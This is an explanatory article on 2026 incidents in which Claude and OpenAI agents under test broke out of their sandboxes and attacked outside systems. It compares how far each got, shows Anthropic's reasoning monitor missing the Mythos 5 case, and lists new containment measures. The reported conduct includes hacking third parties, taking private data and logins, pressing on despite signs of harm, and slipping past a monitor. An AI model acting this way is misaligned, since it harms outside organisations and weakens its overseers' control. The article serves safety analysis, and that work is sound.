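In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which took place in January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The first search had missed the records of this run, and Anthropic found them only in August. The company then searched about 481 million records, including many from training, and found no other case of similar severity.

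### Did Claude think it was in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had said it believed the targets were simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also restarted the internal model that had stopped by itself, and it continued the attack in most of these reruns, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

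Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Because these tests are simulations, a model that says it is in one is correct, and this weakness is hard to avoid.

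The first explanation still matters for containment. Anthropic's prompt gave Claude a false reason to think its actions were harmless, and nobody had checked that the internet connection was closed. A clear list of permitted targets might have prevented some of the attacks, but disconnecting an agent is a more reliable way to keep it off the internet, because an agent can ignore an instruction in a prompt.

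The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents also have a common cause. When the agents could not complete a task as intended, they kept looking for other ways to finish it, although the early version of Opus 4.6 seems to have tried to stop first. OpenAI is now training its models to identify broken tasks and stop, which could reduce such attempts but would not strengthen the sandbox.

### Leaving, copying and lasting

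In other 2026 tests, the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs with live internet access. This count does not measure how often agents left their test environment, because an agent allowed to use the internet can break a rule without leaving. In Anthropic's August test, competing agents wrote self-replicating malware to attack each other.

| Case | Did the system leave? | Did it copy itself? | Did it last? |
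|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, July | Yes, past a barrier | No copy reported; whether weights left is unsettled | No, but notes and access outlasted some runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, by an open connection | No | No, the runs ended |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, by an open connection | No, though 15 systems ran its package | No, and PyPI removed the package after about an hour |
| Anthropic's internal model | Yes, by an open connection | No | No, it stopped by itself |
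| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Yes, by an open connection | No copy reported; Anthropic has studied this case less closely | No, the run ended |
| UK institute's 122 runs | Unsettled by the count | Unsettled by the count | Unsettled by the count |
| Anthropic's competing agents, August | No departure reported | The malware did, but the agents did not | Unsettled |

Anthropic says explicitly that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in the three incidents it disclosed in July.

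Each of the 15 systems downloaded Mythos 5's package from PyPI. This is the easiest case to mistake for self-replication, but Anthropic does not describe the package passing from one system to another, so its reproduction number R was presumably zero. Removing the package from PyPI stopped new downloads.

Agents can do harm without replicating. The agents in these incidents took private data and login details from organisations that had not agreed to the tests, and those organisations had to investigate and repair the damage. A developer that watched only for copies of its model would not have detected this harm.

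Who runs the model also affects who can shut an agent down. OpenAI and Anthropic could end these attacks because the agents depended on the companies' own computers. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon. If someone outside the AI companies ran such agents on rented servers, no AI company could switch them off, though Hugging Face could still block their access to its own systems.

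Whether an agent gets out depends on how well its environment is secured as well as on its ability. OpenAI's agents had to exploit previously unknown flaws, whereas Claude needed only a connection that someone had left open, and it then used basic hacking methods. OpenAI might have learned from a capability threshold that its sandbox was too weak, but someone had to check the connection to find out that Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet.

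### A comparison with the Morris worm

Schneier asks how the attack on Hugging Face differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped, and why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The technical difference is that Morris's worm copied itself onto other people's machines, whereas OpenAI's models stayed at OpenAI and the agents only sent commands to other people's machines.

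Prosecutors had to prove only that Morris intended the unauthorised access. Agents that OpenAI built and ran entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, but the company says that no human directed their actions. The Morris ruling therefore does not settle whether anyone at OpenAI had the necessary intent.

### Pauses and new barriers

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It is cutting high-risk tests off from the internet, including indirect access through other services, and putting two independent layers of network isolation around them. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.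 For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. It has since added monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and set requirements for outside companies that test its unreleased models. It has also given METR access to records and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

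OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But when Anthropic tested its new reasoning monitors on the records of its three July incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A disconnected network does not depend on anyone interpreting the model's reasoning correctly, but it has to stay free of outside connections, including indirect ones through any service that the agents share.
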